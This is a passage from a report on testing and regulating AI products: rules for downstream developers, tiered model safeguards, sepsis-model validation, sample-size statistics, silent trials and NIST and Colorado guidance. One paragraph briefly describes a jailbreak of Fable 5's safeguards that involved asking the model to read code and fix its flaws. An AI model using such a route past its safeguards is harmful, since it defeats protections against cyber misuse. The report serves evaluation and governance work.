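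*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what governments could do about modified models. It uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's foundation model, including by adding a scaffold. The term covers many application builders, but not an employer that uses a finished product unchanged.

A law could require the builders themselves to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities, or to report incidents. This places the duty on whoever made the change, but there are a great many builders, from individuals to large corporations, and the burden would fall hardest on the small ones. Builders may also know too little about the original model to find the risks they have added. A government could limit the rules to the modifications most likely to be dangerous. EU law attempts something like this with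 a threshold based on computing power.

Governments could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting what others can do to its model. The developer might have to add safeguards or forbid some kinds of fine-tuning. Regulators would have far fewer companies to supervise, and those companies usually have more money and expertise. But developers cannot predict every modification, and a cautious one might ban useful changes. If the developer's precautions failed, the regulator might have no direct power over whoever built on the model.

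The lightest approach is to explain how existing liability law applies to developers and publish voluntary guidance, without making new rules. It costs little, but Williams and colleagues doubt it would be enough.

They recommend that governments issue guidance for everyone and include modification risks in any rules for the original developers. Governments should also be ready to add targeted duties for builders that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

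That order makes sense for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, where it can see and restrict fine-tuning. It works less well once the weights are public, because the developer loses that control and the people making dangerous changes are hard to find. For a business such as the CV-software company, a modest duty might be enough. The model developer could supply a standard set of requests that the model ought to refuse, and the business could rerun them after each round of fine-tuning without needing any weapons experts.

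### One model for two groups of customers

When Anthropic released its next model on 9 November 2026, it again set different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it.

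Both products use the same weights, so a test of the model's underlying capabilities gives the same result for both. Only Anthropic's judgement about the customer differs. Vetting the organisation gives Anthropic some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. The check is imperfect, since an approved laboratory can still employ someone with bad intentions or lose control of an account.

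In this arrangement, the developer's and deployer's tests are also not fully separate, because the developer's decision about danger depends on who the deployer is and changes the product the deployer has to validate. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send queries flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 and those flagged by the biology safeguards to Claude Opus 5. Companies that build their own products on the model must set up this fallback themselves.

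Suppose the CV-software company uses Fable 5.2 and the employer is recruiting virologists. Some applicants will describe years of work on dangerous pathogens, and the biology safeguard might flag their CVs. Depending on the builder's settings, an older model might then rank the most experienced candidates while Fable ranks everyone else. An employer that had tested the product on applications for accounting jobs would have no reason to expect this.

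Disputes about safeguards can affect ordinary customers too. According to Riegler and colleagues, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic said the cause was a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. In the meantime, a company using Fable 5 to rank job applicants would have had to stop or switch to another model, and any validation it had done on Fable 5 would not have covered the replacement.

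## The deployer's part: validating a system where it will be used

A deployer validates a system by running it on its own cases, with its own staff, and counting the errors that remain. The seller has usually published performance figures already, but hospitals learned from a tool much simpler than a foundation model that buyers still need to do their own testing.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, is hard to recognise early. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. This standard measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better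 than chance and 1 is perfect.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised an alert for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the patients with an alert, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

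Epic and Singh's team measured sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by detecting that doctors are already worried. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong, but Epic's figure measured performance on a different task from the one the hospital needed done.

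Epic argued that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also miss more cases. The AUROC would not change, because it is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled result of 0.65 from studies with a combined cohort of 922,754. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University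 of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports another Michigan team's finding that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site, and its AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. This time the seller's figure was about right, but it still left out much of what a hospital would need to know:

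| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not have predicted this from Epic's AUROC. The last row depends on how quickly a hospital can run a blood test, which has little to do with the model. All four health systems had retrained the model on their own records, so the study cannot show how it performs as sold.

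The sepsis model turns a patient's records into a single number. A product built on a foundation model also depends on a prompt, a document store and people who read free text, so it can differ between sites in more ways. Each deployer has to measure whether the differences in accuracy are as large.

### When two findings do not join

Reynolds's point that two sound tests need not add up applies to any chain of reasoning in which the conclusion of one study is supposed to be the starting point of the next. In Reynolds's notation, where Warr(C) means that the evidence for an inference C is strong enough for its intended use:

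Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

The last term stands for making the first inference and then the second. To find out whether two studies really meet, an evaluator describes each of them under the five headings that came up earlier (object, population, conditions, outcome and period) and compares the entries. For a model's legal benchmark and a law firm's own study, they might look like this:

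| Field | Developer's benchmark | Law firm's study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One build of the model | The model with its legal database, prompts and lawyers' review |
| Population | New questions written to the same templates | Research requests from the firm's log that fit a written rule |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, tools and scoring | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Serious defects left in the final memo |
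| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both studies are about "legal tasks", but they differ on every line. Each difference needs its own evidence before anyone can use the benchmark to predict the memos' quality. In the sepsis case, a hospital would have seen the problem from the outcome line alone.

Sellers of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or citations, because the products searched trusted legal databases. Reynolds cites tests by Magesh and colleagues in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The products may have improved since, but the sellers had no evidence for the claim when they made it.

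A chain can fail even when all five fields match. Suppose two studies use the same systems and requests. One shows that systems with high benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and the other shows that lawyers catch 90% of defects. The highest-scoring system still might not produce the best final memos, because strong systems might mostly leave out a relevant case, which is hard to notice, while weak ones mostly invent citations, which are easy to check.

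In a made-up example, the strong system writes 10 defective drafts in 100 and the weak one writes 30. Lawyers catch 7 of the strong system's defective drafts and 29 of the weak one's, for an average catch rate of 36 out of 40, or 90%. Applying that average to each system predicts that the lawyers will miss one defective draft from the strong system and three from the weak one, but they actually miss three from the strong system and one from the weak one.

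Averages can hide problems within a single benchmark too. Reynolds describes a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions. The typical model's average score changed by less than one percentage point, while its scores on individual questions changed by almost seven points on average, some up and some down. A deployer whose work resembled the questions that got worse would not see that decline in the average score.

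A deployer can often measure the outcome it cares about directly instead of predicting it from a benchmark. A law firm that measures defects in its own final memos, for example, need not decide whether the model has "legal reasoning ability". The benchmark can still help the firm choose which products to try. But a local study of one product does not show whether benchmark scores predict defects. To learn that, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests.

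### A constructed example: the law firm's test

Reynolds works through such a study for the Ontario law firm mentioned earlier. The firm, its tool and all its results are invented, so they show how to reason about a test but are not evidence of how any real product performs.

The firm first limits the use it wants to approve to drafting one-page memos on two employment-law questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The test excludes requests that lack key facts or concern another jurisdiction. The firm then freezes the configuration, including the model build, the database index, the prompts and the review instructions.

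The deployer develops its prompts and scoring rules on older files. It then tests the tool on later files it has not used, with 200 requests of each type and only one from each client. Two experienced lawyers list the court decisions that each memo must cite before they see any output, so that the tool's search results don't influence what they count as a correct answer.

The tool drafts each memo twice. The second time, the firm adds irrelevant but similar-looking cases near the top of the search results to see whether they mislead the tool. Different lawyers review the two versions. Scorers who do not know which version they have count the defects before review, and other scorers count them afterwards. A memo is defective if it has a citation nobody can trace, cites a passage that does not support the point, or omits a decision on the list.

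Before it opens the later files, the firm also fixes the pass rule described earlier. A use passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and there are no untraceable citations. If the true rate were above that upper bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. A use fails if the corresponding lower bound is above 3% or if an untraceable citation gets through. Any other result is inconclusive.

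| Constructed results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound | Untraceable citations left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper 2.35% | 0 | Passes |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower 5.90% | 2 | Fails |
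| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower 8.41% | 3 | Fails |

One extra defect turns a pass into an unresolved result, even though the observed defect rate is only 1%. Eight more memos without defects would have brought the bound under 3%. But a firm that keeps adding cases until it passes no longer has a true 95% bound, so it should plan any second round in advance. It also should not pool the two termination-clause rows, because results on ordinary searches don't show how the tool performs on misleading ones.

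The pass covers only termination-clause memos from this configuration that the firm's lawyers review line by line, not unreviewed drafts, another office or the next version of the model. It also does not settle whether the firm should use the tool. Reynolds has the firm compare four policies: no tool, search suggestions only, drafting with full review, and drafting with a lighter check. Using no tool might still be best if full review takes longer than writing the memo.

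A firm could abuse this approach by narrowing a failed claim until it passes. Reynolds accepts that writing the claim down beforehand limits this but does not prevent it. The framework is also untested, as nobody has yet compared the decisions evaluators make with and without it.

### How many cases are enough?

Many deployers will hope to see no serious failures at all. How much a clean result proves depends on the number of cases. If a system fails on a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

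n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A tolerance of 3% requires 99 cases without a failure, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires about 2,995. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves the formula and shows that after n cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 200 such cases, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

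These minimums assume that the test finds no failures. At a 3% tolerance, a test that finds one failure must cover 157 cases for the tool to pass, and a test that finds two must cover 208. A firm that plans the smallest possible test should also expect to reject some tools that comfortably meet its standard. A tool with a true failure rate of 1%, for example, has only a 37% chance of getting through 99 cases without a failure.

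A small deployer can do everything right and still have too little data to rule out a serious bias. In the hiring example, suppose the employer has 600 old applications, of which its recruiters consider 60 worth an interview. The employer can use only those 60 to measure how often the product misses a good applicant. If the product misses none of them, the employer can conclude that it misses fewer than about 5% of good applicants. If 15 of the 60 belong to a particular ethnic group, the employer can conclude only that the product misses fewer than 18% of good applicants from that group.

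The cases are also less independent than they look. Applicants for one vacancy share a job description, and a prompt that misrepresents it may lead the system to misrank all of them. Lonkar similarly warns that treating invoices that follow one supplier's template as separate trials can greatly understate the uncertainty. Sixty good applicants for three jobs may therefore provide much less evidence than sixty spread across sixty jobs.

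Testing several claims raises the number of cases needed again. If the employer wants 95% confidence in four claims together, one simple method is to allow each a 1.25% chance of error instead of 5%. With a 3% tolerance, the smallest failure-free test needed for each claim then grows from 99 cases to 144. Reynolds's firm does not make this correction, so its results do not guarantee 95% confidence across all four rows.

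Random sampling is almost useless for measuring very rare errors, because a tester would need about 300,000 cases without a failure to demonstrate 99.999% reliability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer cases. It relies on language models' failures following patterns, which lets testers learn which kinds of question cause failures and sample those more heavily. The experiments tested three small models on maths problems built from templates. This setting suits the method because a computer can generate endless variations and mark the answers, whereas an employer cannot generate real applicants.

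A deployer can still borrow the idea by deliberately collecting difficult cases, such as CVs with career breaks, foreign qualifications or unusual layouts. This is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate in such a sample does not estimate the rate in ordinary use unless the tester adjusts for how common each kind of case is.

A deployer with few cases therefore has to settle for less evidence. Reynolds suggests a lighter study for small firms, with a modest check of closed files, a period of running the tool alongside normal work, and a log of incidents. The firm would approve only a narrow use and record rare failures as an open question. That seems reasonable for a drafting aid when a lawyer checks every word, but much less so for a product that rejects applicants automatically.

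### Testing the reviewers too

Many organisations rely on human review to catch a system's errors. Reynolds's constructed results show why they cannot assume that review will catch the same share of errors in every type of memo. Under ordinary search, the lawyers' review reduces the number of defective memos on termination clauses by 97%, from 38 to 1. For memos on notice periods, the same review reduces the number by only 65%, from 52 to 18. A firm that measured review on termination clauses and applied the 97% figure to notice periods would expect one or two defective memos instead of 18.

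*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers can miss a great deal. The study examined 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Clinicians could press a button to send their notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and get advice back, which they were free to ignore. A panel of physicians then judged the clinicians' first notes, the advice and the final notes.

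The panel found that 99% of the responses agreed with local clinical guidelines, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so at least some of it reached the final notes in 58% of cases where it was given. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

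The clinicians were not reliable without the tool either. The panel had safety concerns about 37% of their first notes, and the tool's advice reduced the risk in 118 cases. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of all consultations. So they often ignored advice that might have helped but accepted more than half of the advice that could have done harm, which no test of the model alone could have revealed.

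Some of the errors were specific to the local setting. The model took "FGC", which the clinicians used for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might avoid both mistakes, but a developer in another country would have little reason to test for either.

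*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later trial that tested whether patients did better when clinicians had a language model. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan facilities to work with or without the model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were slightly lower with the model, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. An independent review found no sign that the tool was unsafe.

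The Kenyan studies provide different evidence, and a clinic would want both kinds. The records show where the advice was wrong and who noticed, which helps to improve the tool. The trial shows that any benefit to patients was probably modest, which may matter more to whoever pays for the tool. But few deployers could run a trial of nearly 10,000 people, and even this one could not rule out a small benefit.

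For a more ordinary validation, Lonkar recommends recording four things about the reviewers: the errors they caught, the errors they accepted, the correct outputs they changed unnecessarily, and the cases they passed on because the answer was unclear. Lonkar also gives a rule for when review is worth the cost. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, r the probability that it is still wrong after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Review pays when

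q < 1 − r − c/L

If a review costs $10, an error costs $500 and 5% of reviewed outputs are still wrong, people should check any output with less than a 93% chance of being correct. If 20% were still wrong after review, the cut-off would fall to 78%. The deployer has to measure this error rate in its own workplace, since it depends on how busy and how skilled the reviewers are. The deployer would also have to test whether the system can reliably estimate an output's chance of being correct, because the rule depends on that estimate.

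### Running the system silently

Old cases, though convenient for testing, can differ from new ones in ways that nobody notices. A deployer can therefore run a system on current cases before it goes live and hide the output from the people making decisions. This is called a silent trial or shadow trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as prospective testing in the intended setting that does not affect patient care or the institution's operations.

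*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. The new infants differed from those in the development data in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these problems, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Without the silent trial, doctors would have discovered the fault while using the model to treat children.

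Silent running also exposes mistakes in the test itself. *DEPLOYR*, an account of software for putting models into hospital records, mentions broken data connections and studies in which past cases were selected using information nobody would have had at the time. An employer would make the second mistake if it tested a CV-ranking product only on applicants who had completed every stage of hiring, because in live use the product would have to rank everyone who applied.

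Another reason to test a system before people see its output is that they change the results once they act on it. Wong and colleagues tested the second sepsis model after it had gone live. Its alerts may have prompted doctors to order more tests and antibiotics, and because the study used those orders to identify sepsis, this could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The number of sepsis cases had not risen noticeably, which is reassuring. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

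This problem is worse in hiring, because the employer learns so little about the applicants its recruiters never looked at. The employer could keep collecting some evidence about low-ranked applicants by adding a few of them, chosen at random, to the recruiters' pile without telling the recruiters which ones.

A silent trial takes time to collect enough cases. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital ran a model silently for six months and collected 1,052 admissions, about a third of the number needed to demonstrate a failure rate below 0.1%. Because staff don't see the output, a silent trial cannot show whether they would catch the model's errors, so the deployer also needs a supervised period of live use.

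The term "silent trial" guarantees little on its own. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found no clear guidelines for such trials, and that hospitals vary greatly in how they run them and what they measure. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in medical AI. A buyer who hears that a product passed a silent trial elsewhere should ask where it ran and which errors the testers counted.

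### After launch

Monitoring continues the test in live use. Reynolds's firm would keep recording defects, corrections, review times and incidents. When a material change requires a retest, the firm can usually reuse the list of eligible requests, the scoring rules and the method for preparing correct answers, but it would need new evidence about the output of a materially different model.

Monitoring also adds cases over time, which helps small deployers. A firm that checks 25 memos a month will have 100 after four months, just enough for a clean test at a 3% tolerance. This works only if the product stays the same throughout. If the seller replaces the model after two months, the firm has 50 cases for each of two systems and cannot pool them.

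Launching first and testing later is still unsafe. Reynolds points out that letting a high-stakes system cause harm to learn whether it is safe only shifts the burden of the uncertainty, in practice onto the people it harms. There is also little evidence that organisations monitor well. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI after launch, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and plans for retiring a tool, but few studies of how organisations do these things.

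Retesting also depends on the seller. If the seller will not keep the tested version available, or will not explain what has changed, Reynolds would approve only a narrower or conditional use. Reynolds also accepts that rapid model changes will sometimes make the planned use impractical.

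## How NIST's guidance assigns the testing

NIST has published voluntary guidance on both kinds of test. Its 2024 generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, covers risks ranging from weapons to biased output, and any organisation that builds or uses generative AI can follow it. Its draft misuse guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, cover only deliberate harm and focus on companies that train foundation models. Together the two documents come fairly close to the simple split between developers and deployers, but neither gives deployers a clear testing role.

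### The generative AI profile

The profile supplements the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide that NIST released in January 2023. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under "map", it works out how people will use a system and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results.

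NIST lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, then suggests 212 actions to address them, in 49 tables. Each table starts with an outcome from the 2023 framework, such as evaluating a system's security. The actions come next, followed by tags for the kinds of task involved, such as AI development, AI deployment, operation and monitoring, or TEVV (test, evaluation, validation and verification).

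The tags describe work rather than companies, and they apply to a whole table of actions. NIST warns that some actions in a table may concern development and others deployment, and it leaves each organisation to decide which apply to it. The guidance has no separate lists for developers and deployers.

NIST's approach has an advantage over legal definitions when a deployer modifies a product. If the employer in the hiring example retrained the CV product on its own records, it would be doing development work, so the development actions would be relevant whether or not it had legally become a "developer".

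The tags are less helpful for working out who should run a test. The AI deployment tag appears on 30 of the 49 tables, and the AI development tag on only 11. Most of the testing is under MEASURE 2. Nine of its 11 tables have the deployment tag and one has the development tag. But a builder such as the CV-software company also performs deployment tasks, and only the model developer could carry out some of the actions in the tables with the deployment tag, so these counts don't show that NIST expects deployers to do nearly all the testing.

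### Five actions and who could do them

In the codes below, MS stands for "measure" and MG for "manage".

| Suggested action | Development or deployment tag? | Who could do it in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.6-002: check training data for bias, private data or weapons information | Deployment | The model developer for the original data; the CV-software company for anything it adds |
| MS-2.7-008: verify that fine-tuning has not weakened safety and security controls | Deployment | Whoever did the fine-tuning |
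| MS-2.11-002: measure performance across demographic groups | Deployment | The CV-software company across its customers; the employer for its own vacancies |
| MG-3.1-003: reassess a third-party model for uses that its first tests did not cover | Deployment | The CV-software company or the employer |
| MG-3.2-003: document a pre-trained model's data, architecture and training | Deployment | The model developer; other companies can record only what it tells them |

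An employer that followed the tags literally would try to search training data it has never seen. The documentation action under MANAGE 3.2 is almost as impractical. NIST suggests recording details such as how long training took and which settings the developer used, which the CV-software company cannot work out from the finished model. The company can document how it adapted the model, which is another MANAGE 3.2 action. NIST adds that access to the model from before fine-tuning makes it easier to find which change caused a fault.

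NIST suggests that an organisation write a test plan for dangerous capabilities before it develops a highly capable model, then check periodically whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Only a model developer could write that plan before the model exists. But the table's only tag is "governance and oversight", so this guidance is harder to find by looking under the development or deployment tags.

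Domain validation fits best under MEASURE 2.3, whose stated outcome is to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment. Its four actions are to consider benchmark scores when choosing a model to adapt, check claims about the model's capabilities with empirically validated methods, share the results with people such as those who approve a release, and use a purpose-built test environment. These are reasonable steps, but the employer would still have to decide for itself whether to try the product on its old applications, how many it would need, and what error rate to accept.

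Barrett and colleagues' Berkeley guidance, which builds on the same framework, is more direct about which tests belong to model developers.

### Laboratory tests and real use

NIST warns in Appendix A of the profile that current methods of testing before deployment may be inadequate, that companies may not apply them systematically, and that the tests may not match the conditions of use. For example, a model that passes a professional licensing exam may still be unreliable in that profession. Attempts to get past a model's safeguards may also show little about its ordinary accuracy.

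Much testing relies on benchmark datasets or simulations, and the results may not carry over to real work. NIST expects the gap between test results and real-world performance to be wider for generative AI, because small changes to a prompt can alter the output and people use the systems in many ways. The sepsis studies found a similar gap in a much simpler tool.

NIST suggests field testing, in which an organisation simulates the conditions of use and studies how people interact with the system. With a large group of users, the organisation can estimate how often a harm is likely to occur. For the CV product, this might mean giving recruiters a mock vacancy and watching how they use the ranking. NIST doesn't assign field testing to anyone, but the CV-software company or the employer could arrange it more easily than the model developer.

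NIST also recommends red teams and says the quality of their work depends on their members' backgrounds. Members should know the field and the social setting in which people will use the system. An employer's recruiters could be useful members even if they know nothing about AI security, because they know what applicants try.

NIST points out that foundation models can become single points of failure when many products depend on them. Suppose 40 employers buy products built on a model that gives low rankings to people with career breaks. One applicant could miss an interview at all 40, even though each employer's validation found only a few overlooked applicants. Someone would have to compare results across employers to see the full effect. NIST accepts that current tests cannot precisely estimate effects on this scale, and it doesn't say who should look for them.

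### Components from other companies

One of the profile's 12 risks is "value chain and component integration", which covers faults that enter a product through datasets, models or software from other companies. NIST says generative AI makes this risk worse, partly because the training data may be too large for people to check and because foundation models are so difficult to train that many products reuse the same few.

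Benchmark datasets also sometimes have wrong answers marked as correct, so a builder that chooses a model by its benchmark scores may be relying on scores distorted by the dataset creators' mistakes.

NIST's suggestions here are mostly about purchasing. An organisation could ask for a contract that lets it evaluate a supplier's processes, requires the supplier to report serious incidents, and settles who is liable when a system changes over time. NIST also suggests testing fallback arrangements. The CV-software company could do this to find out what happens when a safeguard passes a virologist's CV to an older model.

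These suggestions are for the buyer, and the supplier is free to refuse them. A large hospital group might get the clause it wants, but a small builder has much less bargaining power.

### The misuse guidelines

The draft of NIST AI 800-1 is clearer about who does what. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sets seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, mitigate it, monitor for misuse, and disclose what the organisation has done. The draft focuses on the model's initial developer, which knows the model best, can reduce a risk before it spreads to a range of products, and controls how the model first becomes available.

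NIST then describes what others can do, from cloud companies to members of the public. It groups builders and deployers with companies that adapt models. This group can start from the developer's information and consult all seven objectives if necessary, but NIST directs it particularly to those on mitigation and monitoring. NIST directs independent testers to more of the objectives, including measurement.

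In the hiring example, the CV-software company would read what the model developer had published about dangerous capabilities. It might then block requests unrelated to CVs and watch for customers who try to get around the block. It would not normally run its own weapons tests. Relying on the developer's information is a sensible use of a small company's time, provided that information is good.

According to the Institute, a developer could document its capability tests well by recording the tasks, the results, a representative sample of the test data, and enough about the method for someone else to repeat it. The developer could also explain how the tasks relate to the misuse it is worried about, and how uncertain that link is. But it may keep these records for internal use, or share sensitive details only with national security authorities. A builder could therefore have very little of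 this information to work from.

The draft is also vague about finished products. The Institute suggests repeating the capability tests at that stage and having red teams attack the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a product. A developer can do all this with its own products, but it may never see the CV-software company's product. That company would then have to realize that its product needed testing and decide to test it.

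The draft, NIST AI 800-1, does not cover accidents. If the product unintentionally ranked applicants unfairly, the employer would have to go back to the 212 actions in the profile.

A company can meet an objective with methods other than the Institute's, though the draft suggests that it document why the alternative works at least as well. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed the wider guidance for the supply chain but asked for risk thresholds. Thresholds would help builders too, since a developer's statement that a risk is acceptable is hard to interpret without knowing what the developer would have considered unacceptable.

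### After the executive order

Both documents grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, five days after the Institute released its second draft. Neither document had created legal duties, so the revocation did not change companies' obligations under them. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

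NIST still offers the profile on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, although it is revising the 2023 framework on which the profile is based. The misuse guidelines were still a second draft a year after comments closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

Parts of the profile are also out of date. In 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning biological attacks little more help than a search engine, and it deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. In 2026 Anthropic judged that one of its models could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon, so that risk is no longer speculative. A company that relied on the profile's description of the danger would now underestimate it.

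NIST has continued to produce guidance, including NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report on monitoring systems after deployment. In April it published a concept note for a profile to guide operators of critical infrastructure. Those operators are deployers, and advice for one kind of deployer could be much more specific than the 2024 profile. A separate cybersecurity profile is still a draft, listed as "Reviewing Comments" on NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page. Some of NIST's guidance now uses "SI" because a September 2026 executive order told agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

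NIST is also grading models itself. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to measure models' performance in selected areas. If the data stay private, developers will find it harder to train models on the answers. The grades could help the CV-software company choose a model, but the employer would still have to test the finished product with its own applicants and recruiters.

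In August 2026, the White House finalised another voluntary framework, this one for testing the most advanced models. It had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Builders and deployers therefore cannot use the framework to tell what a developer has tested.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying responsibilities for incidents across model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. The bulletin describes the report from NIST's May 2026 workshop on incident management.

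### When each company chooses its own actions

Voluntary guidance can still help a company that wants to test well but does not know where to begin. It also gives buyers and sellers a common text to refer to. An employer could ask the CV-software company for evidence that it had carried out MS-2.7-008 after every round of fine-tuning, which is more precise than asking whether the product is safe. Legislators can use the guidance too, as Colorado's did when they made NIST's framework a standard in the 2024 act.

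But the profile does little to stop each company from leaving a test to the others. The model developer, the CV-software company and the employer could all skip the comparison between demographic groups and still truthfully say they had followed the profile, since NIST lets them decide which actions apply.

NIST suggests a record similar to the one of omitted tests described earlier. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations document which risks they cannot measure and why, and a lack of resources counts as a reason. But NIST's guidance does not oblige the seller to hand over the record or the employer to act on it, so ensuring that someone runs the omitted tests would require a contract or a law.

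## Colorado's 2024 law and its 2026 replacement

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 in 2024, then repealed it two years later, before it took effect. It was the first comprehensive state AI law in the US to require developers and deployers to use reasonable care, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, drops that duty and mostly requires companies to pass on information.

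### What the 2024 act covered

The act addressed discrimination, so it did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. It applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", meaning one about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", or unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability.

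The bill as introduced would also have imposed duties on developers of foundation models. They would have had to document how they trained and designed each model, and explain its capabilities and limits to companies that wanted to build it into their own systems. The Colorado General Assembly removed those duties before passing the bill. The "developer" was therefore usually the company that made the decision system, such as the CV-software company.

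### What developers had to document

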